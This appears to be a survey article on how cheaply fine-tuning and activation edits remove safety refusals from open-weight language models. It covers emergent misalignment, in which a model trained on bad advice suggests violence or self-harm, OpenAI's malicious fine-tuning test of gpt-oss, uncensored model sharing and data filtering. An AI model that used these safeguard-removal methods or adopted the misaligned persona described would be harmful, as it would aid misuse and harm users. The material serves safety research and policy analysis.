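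Training on ten examples raised the number of GPT-3.5 Turbo answers that got the top score from 6 to 293 out of 330, and cost less than $0.20. Training Llama on ten examples updated its weights only five times. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety tuning. Ten examples can't teach a model much about 11 kinds of wrongdoing, so in Donoway and colleagues' terms, the training must mostly have brought out an ability the model already had rather than taught it a new one.

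Fine-tuning on the harmless datasets weakened refusals less, but the effect matters to people who do not want to remove safeguards. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a chat model for high school students and trusts the original safety tuning without checking whether it still works. In both models, refusals about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others. Because harmless data can also weaken refusals, screening the examples that customers submit to a closed model's fine-tuning service is an incomplete protection.

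A score of 5 means GPT-4 judged that an answer seriously violated the policy, not that the malware would run or the fraud would succeed.

The second group, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, worked with a much larger open-weight model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), they trained a LoRA adapter on artificial examples of harmful requests and answers. They did this on one graphics processor for less than $200, including the cost of generating the examples. The original model refused 744 (95%) of 783 harmful questions in seven categories, and with the adapter it refused five (0.6%).

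Lermen and colleagues also asked 103 questions about copyright violations. The adapted model refused about 12 of them, so the effect had spread to a category missing from the training examples. They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and a person read all the adapted model's answers to find refusals the search had missed. They did not publish the adapter, the training data or their exact method.

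Costs fell quickly after that. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety tuning from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the next generation of Meta's model, in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the eight-billion-weight version in five minutes for less than $0.50. The resulting adapter takes up less than 100 megabytes. As with likeness adapters, one person can train it and others can download it.

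### Whether newer models hold up better

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues repeated the half of the 2023 experiment that used harmless data, this time on eight open-weight chat models. They trained each model three times on each of five datasets, with different random choices each time. In total they produced 138 fine-tuned models, some of them by retraining all the weights.

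They then gave each model 288 harmful requests, and a second language model judged whether it complied. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138. The table covers the runs with LoRA adapters, 15 for each model.

| Model | Year of release | Compliance before | Runs that weakened refusal | Compliance after those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
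| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 0.7% | 9 | 34–59% |
| Ministral-8B | 2024 | 24.3% | 9 | 46–92% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 2024 | 1.0% | 10 | 12–48% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2025 | 7.3% | 4 | 18–24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 3.1% | 9 | 23–34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2025 | 1.4% | 7 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 2.1% | 9 | 13–22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 0.7% | 9 | 11–22% |

The 2025 models lost fewer of their refusals, perhaps partly because several of them are larger. But Qwen3-8B still did better than Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of similar size. Its advantage was smaller when Cao and colleagues retrained all the weights on the instruction datasets, which raised compliance to 41–71% for Qwen3-8B and 54–84% for Llama.

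The kind of data mattered more than the model. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 adapter runs on the first seven models in the table, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. A set of medical exam questions never weakened it, and school mathematics problems did so only in OLMo-2-13B. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B started to list steps after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on the mathematics problems. Repeated runs with the same model and data also differed by chance, by up to 26 points. A company that fine-tunes a chat model therefore has to test the copy it will use.

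Fine-tuning on harmless data is a mild test of a model's refusals, because someone who wants to remove them can choose harmful examples. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards, even ones designed to resist tampering.

Safeguards show no sign of improvement in GLM-5.3, a 2026 open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. Anthropic, which published the analysis, makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. It also runs Claude on its own systems, where it can place filters around the model, so the comparison does not isolate how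 well each model's own refusals hold up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in a separate set of Anthropic's tests, a version of GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request.

Newer models thus seem somewhat less likely to lose their refusals by accident, but these results give no evidence that deliberately removing the refusals is much harder.

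### Why the first few words matter so much

A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each position. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to find out where in an answer safety tuning has its effect.

Write p for the probabilities of the safety-tuned model and q for those of the base model it came from. Their difference at one position is

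D = Σ p(w) · log₂(p(w) / q(w)),

summed over all tokens w. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the safety-tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model 0.3 and 0.7, then D is about 1.6 bits. If the two models give the same probabilities, D is zero. Over 330 harmful answers, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, for both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma.

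The openings of refusals are also very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Starting an answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" makes even a base model with no safety tuning much safer. It cut the harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2's base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. In ordinary text, an apology like this rarely precedes detailed help, and the base models had learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety tuning can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing how an answer opens.

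The same shortcut leaves the rest of the answer poorly protected. A safety-tuned model was more likely to continue a harmful answer when it started further into one, with the rate rising from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data, since people who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise.

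Fine-tuning quickly undoes a change that is concentrated in so few tokens. It adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ log₂ p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where x is the request and y_t is token number t of the example answer. Each token adds its cost in bits, as in Donoway and colleagues' measure, so a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6. A safety-tuned model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the largest errors are at the start, and training changes the start most. With 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Later training methods, such as the one in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), extend the effect of safety tuning further into the answer.

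### A narrow feature inside the model

Refusal is also concentrated in one part of a model's internal activity. As a model processes text, its layers pass along a list of thousands of numbers for each token. A direction is a fixed pattern across such a list, which can be present more or less strongly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and found that refusal in each model depended largely on one direction.

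The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests without this direction, and they refused even harmless ones when there was more of it. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous. Damage to a model might also stop it from refusing harmful requests, but would hardly make it refuse a question about yoga.

Permanently altering a 70-billion-weight model to reduce its refusals cost less than $5 in computing. The altered Llama 2 models complied with 61% to 80% of harmful requests in a standard test, but with only 4% to 23% when Meta's standard safety instructions were in place. Those instructions are text placed before the conversation, so anyone who runs the model privately can leave them out.

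Refusal now appears to involve more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each, though the directions shared a common core. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The common core would still explain why changing one direction has such a broad effect.

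Cao and colleagues' experiment helps connect the internal feature to the opening words. They wanted to know whether a fine-tuned model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or still does so but refuses less. For each original model they trained a linear formula, called a probe, that turns the internal numbers into a harmfulness score. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. The measure of how well it separates the two kinds of request is

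d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores.

They measured d′ at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses its first word. At the end of the request, d′ was between 97% and 113% of its original value in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, d′ fell to a median of 38% of its original value in models whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. In the weakened models, the gap between the averages shrank to about 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of about 1.3. These changes would reduce d′ to 0.53 / 1.3, or about 41% of its original value, close to the observed median.

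Some of this loss is an ordinary effect of fine-tuning. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also became less accurate just before the answer. But its d′ fell only to 58% of its original value in the models with weakened refusals, and the drop was less closely related to the change in refusals. Across all the fine-tuned models, the more compliance rose, the less of the harmfulness probe's original d′ remained just before the answer (rank correlation −0.87).

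So the models still contained information about which requests are harmful. Cao and colleagues stress that a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it. But their results suggest that fine-tuning mainly weakens the step from that information to the first word of a refusal. If so, a company repairing a fine-tuned model would have to restore that step rather than retrain the model to recognize harmful requests.

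### How much general ability survives

Removing a model's refusals causes little loss of ability on the usual tests. A larger loss would itself limit misuse. With Lermen and colleagues' adapter, Llama 2-Chat 70B's score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

Arditi and colleagues compared original and altered models on several tests. For the largest model in each of five families, scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points on MMLU and between −0.7 and +1.5 on school mathematics. Across all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score that changed by more than chance could explain.

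The exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The five largest models all scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on it. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss, so a change to refusals may affect these answers directly. Earlier researchers who removed safeguards by fine-tuning saw a similar drop.

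Fine-tuning for too long can also make a model's answers worse. In the 2023 experiments, the harmfulness rate did not keep rising with more passes through Alpaca, and Qi and colleagues suspected that the models had become too closely fitted to the training data to answer harmful requests well.

None of these benchmarks measures the quality of the answers that the model previously refused to give. MMLU and HellaSwag use multiple-choice questions that the original models would answer anyway. One of the sample answers that Lermen and colleagues published is a fake newspaper article denying the risks of smoking, which requires fluent writing but little expertise. Determining whether a model without refusals could help a specialist do something dangerous requires separate tests of dangerous abilities.

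### Harmful behaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour that has nothing to do with the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code, and the resulting model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because the model can give harmful answers to harmless requests.

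Betley and colleagues' control conditions narrowed down the cause. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code in an educational context. The second control is more informative because the model still learned to write code with security holes, but the apparent reason for writing it was different.

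Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then asked the models 44 questions designed to reveal malicious or illegal suggestions. Models trained on wrong advice became broadly misaligned whatever the subject, while those trained on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

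Losing safety tuning cannot fully explain the misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning on the bad advice, the model scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems, but it was not broadly misaligned. Afterwards it was about as misaligned as the safety-tuned copies had become.

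The researchers next looked for the change inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each of which is a direction that tends to appear with particular kinds of text. They then tested the effect of adding or subtracting 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad advice. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest corresponded to what they called a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better.

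On this explanation, the model learned during pretraining to write as many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. A malicious character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the whole character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused a previously well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

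These experiments are good evidence that the features influence the behaviour, since changing them changes the answers in both directions. They don't explain why training strengthens those features rather than something narrower. Domingues and colleagues describe the explanation as contested. Some researchers emphasise the intention implied by the training data, which would fit the educational control, and others emphasise properties of the training process. The experiments behind these explanations used different models, data and training settings, so nobody has compared the explanations fairly.

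The rates are also hard to compare. Many studies use about fifty questions or fewer, sometimes under ten, and results vary with the questions, the judging model and the cutoff score for misalignment. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested eight open-weight models and 13 harmful training datasets with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded questions on the same subject as the training data. For all but one dataset, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in different ways, so an auditor who checks only the overall rate may miss the behaviour that matters for a particular use.

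The danger for ordinary users of fine-tuning may be smaller than the most striking examples suggest. The datasets with strong effects mostly contained deliberate mistakes written by another model. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from natural, human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. They also removed all the measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples. Light fine-tuning can thus restore good behaviour as easily as it disturbs it, if whoever controls the model wants to restore it.

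### Models shared without their safeguards

Many people deliberately remove refusals from models and share the results. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored" or with similar terms, according to Stokel-Walker in *Transformer*. Hugging Face already had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, so the tagged models were at most about 0.3% of the total.

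The count does not measure how much harm these models could do, how capable they are, or how often people use them. It relies on tags chosen by uploaders, so it misses stripped models without such a tag, as well as those that people keep private. It also includes different versions of the same original model. Some uploaders publish their own test results, and one reported that a stripped version of GLM-5.3 refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

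Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into or disrupt computer systems or to generate malicious code. A model without refusals has many other uses, so it doesn't necessarily break this rule. In early October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Others advertised in similar ways remained, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment.

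The people who make and use these models give several legitimate reasons for doing so. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety tuning and regards that tuning as censorship, told Stokel-Walker that the result is "an answering machine". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Transformer article, he says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. A defender may need a model to explain or reproduce an attack, and a refusal can stop that work as effectively as it stops a criminal. Neither article gives figures on who downloads the models, so Weidmann's claim about demand is hard to check.

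Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks, and points out that uploaders lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it cheaper to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

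Woodward agrees that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering stripped models to everyone. The costs reported since 2023 support both points. Fine-tuning costs a few dollars, which will not deter someone who knows how to do it, so a ban on one site would do little to stop them. It could still hinder people without the skill, who now need only download a file.

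## OpenAI's test of how dangerous its open model could be made

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with 117 billion weights, in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what it could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release the resulting models. Developers of open-weight models often report the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals for a few dollars, so this rate is a poor guide to what a determined person could do with the model.

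OpenAI could not change or withdraw gpt-oss once people had copies, so it had to judge before release what a skilled adversary might turn the model into.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI asked whether an adversary could bring gpt-oss to that level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) answers no to both.

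### How the researchers trained the model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could train an existing model much further but could not build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. It first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with slight changes to the settings, the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science.

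For biology, OpenAI trained the model to answer questions using a web browser. The training data included public and in-house biology questions and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. OpenAI added the protocols because early versions fell furthest short of human experts at finding such errors.

For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They let the model use a browser and a command line with security tools but blocked websites that contained solutions.

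### Results in biology

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both fields. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent the most that people could get from the public version by evading its safeguards. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines these results with the expert scores in the model card.

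| Benchmark | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (multiple choice) | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | Median 42% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
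| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% for a strong expert | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |

A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile. o3 also ranks first on Tacit Knowledge in the model card, but OpenAI tested the final release for the card and a slightly earlier version for the study.

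The last row shows why refusals are a poor guide to what a model can do. The untuned gpt-oss scored 0% on the long written answers because it refused to give them, and the tuned model scored above the experts. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In Donoway and colleagues' terms, the training seems mostly to have brought out abilities the model already had.

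SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computing power on each question, by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer, but scores did not rise.

### Results in cybersecurity

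The cybersecurity training achieved much less. On professional-level challenges that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error. According to the model card, the tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also had models attempt a whole attack on each of five simulated computer networks, and none succeeded on any of them without hints.

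The score for the challenges counts a problem as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. To estimate what a more persistent attacker could achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α measures how much a new attempt differs from the earlier ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a 5% chance of success grows to 46% after 12 attempts. If α is 0.5, attempts tend to fail in the same way, and 12 of them give only 16%. With the values that fitted gpt-oss, an attacker would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for weaknesses, but would be hard to hide on a live system.

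Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that helped most in biology, helped little in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on a promising approach. Other training and sampling methods added at most four points.

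The cybersecurity result is therefore reassuring about gpt-oss but not about open-weight models in general. If a lack of general skill at long tasks held the model back, a later model with more of that skill could do much better without any malicious training.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the extra risk a release creates, given what people could already do without it. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss added little marginal risk because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. The company gave this argument more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little to limit misuse after publishing the weights.

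Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an adversary could do with those models. This bias worked against OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk was small. If a rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss even without fine-tuning, the case for that conclusion is stronger.

On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the original gpt-oss and the tuned version did significantly better than the rivals. OpenAI built this benchmark from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online, so the models could not simply have memorised the answers. All models still scored below the strong experts, but "little marginal risk" summarises mixed results.

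Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16. Even a model that adds no new ability may give more people access to existing ones. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could affect marginal risk, but they did not measure it.

The estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss also depended on when it was compared with other models. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the tuned model generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the tuned model. The estimate therefore fell within weeks without any change to gpt-oss.

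Judging each release only by its marginal risk can miss how small increases add up. Suppose every new open-weight model scores three points higher on a dangerous task than the best one already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI assessed the absolute risk of gpt-oss against the High threshold.

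### How well the testers matched a real adversary

OpenAI's researchers used the company's own training system, which few outsiders could equal, and were probably better at reinforcement learning than most people who would want to misuse the model. But an adversary might bring more than skill in training models. Wallace and colleagues describe their datasets as relatively small and their tools as basic, and note that others have improved performance by having several AI agents share a task.

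The researchers also did not further pretrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. Doing so might have raised the scores more than reinforcement learning did, because many harmful abilities depend on knowledge. They cite a comparison with another OpenAI model as a hint that this extra pretraining would not bring quick gains.

The assumed limit on the adversary's computing is also debatable. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, within a seven-figure budget. The sum excludes staff, data and failed experiments, so an adversary could not reproduce the model for that price. Expertise may be a greater obstacle than computing, but more people acquire it over time.

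Someone with no harmful intentions could produce a harmful version of the model. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI treated this case as outside the scope of the review. The case matters because the High threshold concerns help for novices, who could not do the training themselves but could download the result.

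### From benchmark scores to harm

Most of the benchmarks used harmless questions to measure skills that would also matter for harmful work. Their results can overstate or understate the danger. A person may get correct written advice and still fail at the laboratory work, and gpt-oss cannot process images, which limits its use there. But a model that is poor at finding errors in a protocol could still save someone time on other steps.

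The evidence for placing the models below High also depended heavily on one skill, finding errors in protocols. METR points out that o3 had scored above the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. o3 also scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench, a later test of the same skill. If finding errors in protocols were less of an obstacle in practice than OpenAI supposed, these results would be much less reassuring. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

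TroubleshootingBench is also small, with 52 scored questions, so a score near 36% has a standard error of about 6.7 points if the model tries each question once. The expert threshold is the 80th percentile of 12 people's scores, which is roughly the third-best score. A different group of scientists could easily have moved the threshold by several points.

### What the outside reviewers changed

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method of OpenAI's study, using a draft, details of the training data and earlier results from a different model. OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat the fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

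The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. After the review, the company reran ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated performance. It also added training data on finding errors in protocols, introduced TroubleshootingBench, and reported models' refusals separately from their failures.

OpenAI did not adopt three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best in every evaluation, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to measure what someone could do with a closed model if they turned to an open one whenever it refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little about truly harmful tasks. OpenAI thereby conceded a gap in the benchmarks, because an open-weight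 model might help with exactly the tasks that closed models refuse.

The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it measured something the others did not.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and considers five of its six most urgent ones fully implemented. In the sixth, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI first described its decision as "a holistic process" and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the High threshold.

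METR's review did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

### Open-weight models since the test

A test before release can only use the methods available at the time, but people can keep modifying the weights for years. An independent study, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), reports that researchers found a new way to make open-weight models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, more capable at harmful tasks by training them on seemingly harmless answers from a stronger closed model. How dangerous an adversary can make gpt-oss may therefore depend partly on closed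 models that did not exist when OpenAI tested it.

Newer open-weight models probably matter more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models have already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months in September.

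The gap between open and closed models is wider on some measures. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, matches the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not.

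In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and thought it needed stronger safeguards. If biology follows the general trend, even a ten-month lag means that open-weight models caught up with that system by May 2026, and the best of them have by now passed it. This is a rough inference from general scores, and a direct test could overturn it. But a developer can no longer rely on every available model having low capability, as OpenAI could for cybersecurity in 2025. A new model could also reach High and still add little risk, because comparable weights are already public.

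Few developers have published a direct test of how dangerous their open models could be made. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after deliberate tampering. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

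Some newer safety reports compare many models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, compares the biological risk of a new model, Beam, with that of 12 open models, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Its developer concludes that Beam has a "Limited" effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks and on the risk of losing control of AI. The models answered the biology knowledge questions in one turn and without tools, whereas OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to look things up. Scores from such tests may understate what the models could do for a well-equipped user.

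Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the current Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen models on the scale of OpenAI's. Anthropic's tests of a version of GLM-5.3 without its restrictions come closest to the first stage of OpenAI's test, the removal of refusals. They do not measure how much more capable the model would become if someone with a million dollars trained it further in biology or cybersecurity.

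## Models trained without dangerous material

Fine-tuning removes a chat model's refusals with little effort because the knowledge needed to answer is still in the weights. With data filtering, the developer leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model learns little about the subject. Anyone who removes the refusals would then have to teach the model that subject.

Researchers and developers have tried filtering out text about biological threats, the genomes and proteins of viruses, and material on computer hacking. Filtering clearly lowered models' ability in biology, though the computing needed to retrain a filtered model can cost less than $100. It made only a small difference to hacking ability, even before any retraining.

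### A filter for biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on the same text with documents related to biological threats filtered out. They then tested the models for "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon maker would need. They did not test whether a model could help make a weapon.

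The full filter has two stages, because analyzing the full text of hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computing. The first stage looks for words from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents contain fewer than two of these words and pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small text classifier estimates how likely each of the remaining documents is to contain the unwanted material, to avoid removing harmless ones such as a medical article that mentions pathogens. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the language model did.

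O'Brien and colleagues relied mostly on the cruder first stage. Their strong filter deleted every document with two or more listed words, which was 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Their weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. Both filters therefore removed a lot of harmless biology, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge in their later review of open problems.

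Filtering did not lower the models' scores on reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning or exam questions outside biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer to a biothreat question separately, they did no better than chance.

Multiple-choice questions gave a less clear result, partly because test-takers can often guess the answer. Picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on the public version of the test, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one but higher than a model with a competing safeguard.

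The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the public test because the researchers stopped training it at that point to save computing power for other experiments. The comparison is therefore between a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge and one that has a modest amount of it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether a larger model would learn more from the dangerous material that a filter misses.

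### Filtering compared with unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. They report that the models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in their comparison could withstand.

Those safeguards are unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text while pointing it in a direction unrelated to the original one on dangerous text, so that later layers can no longer use it.

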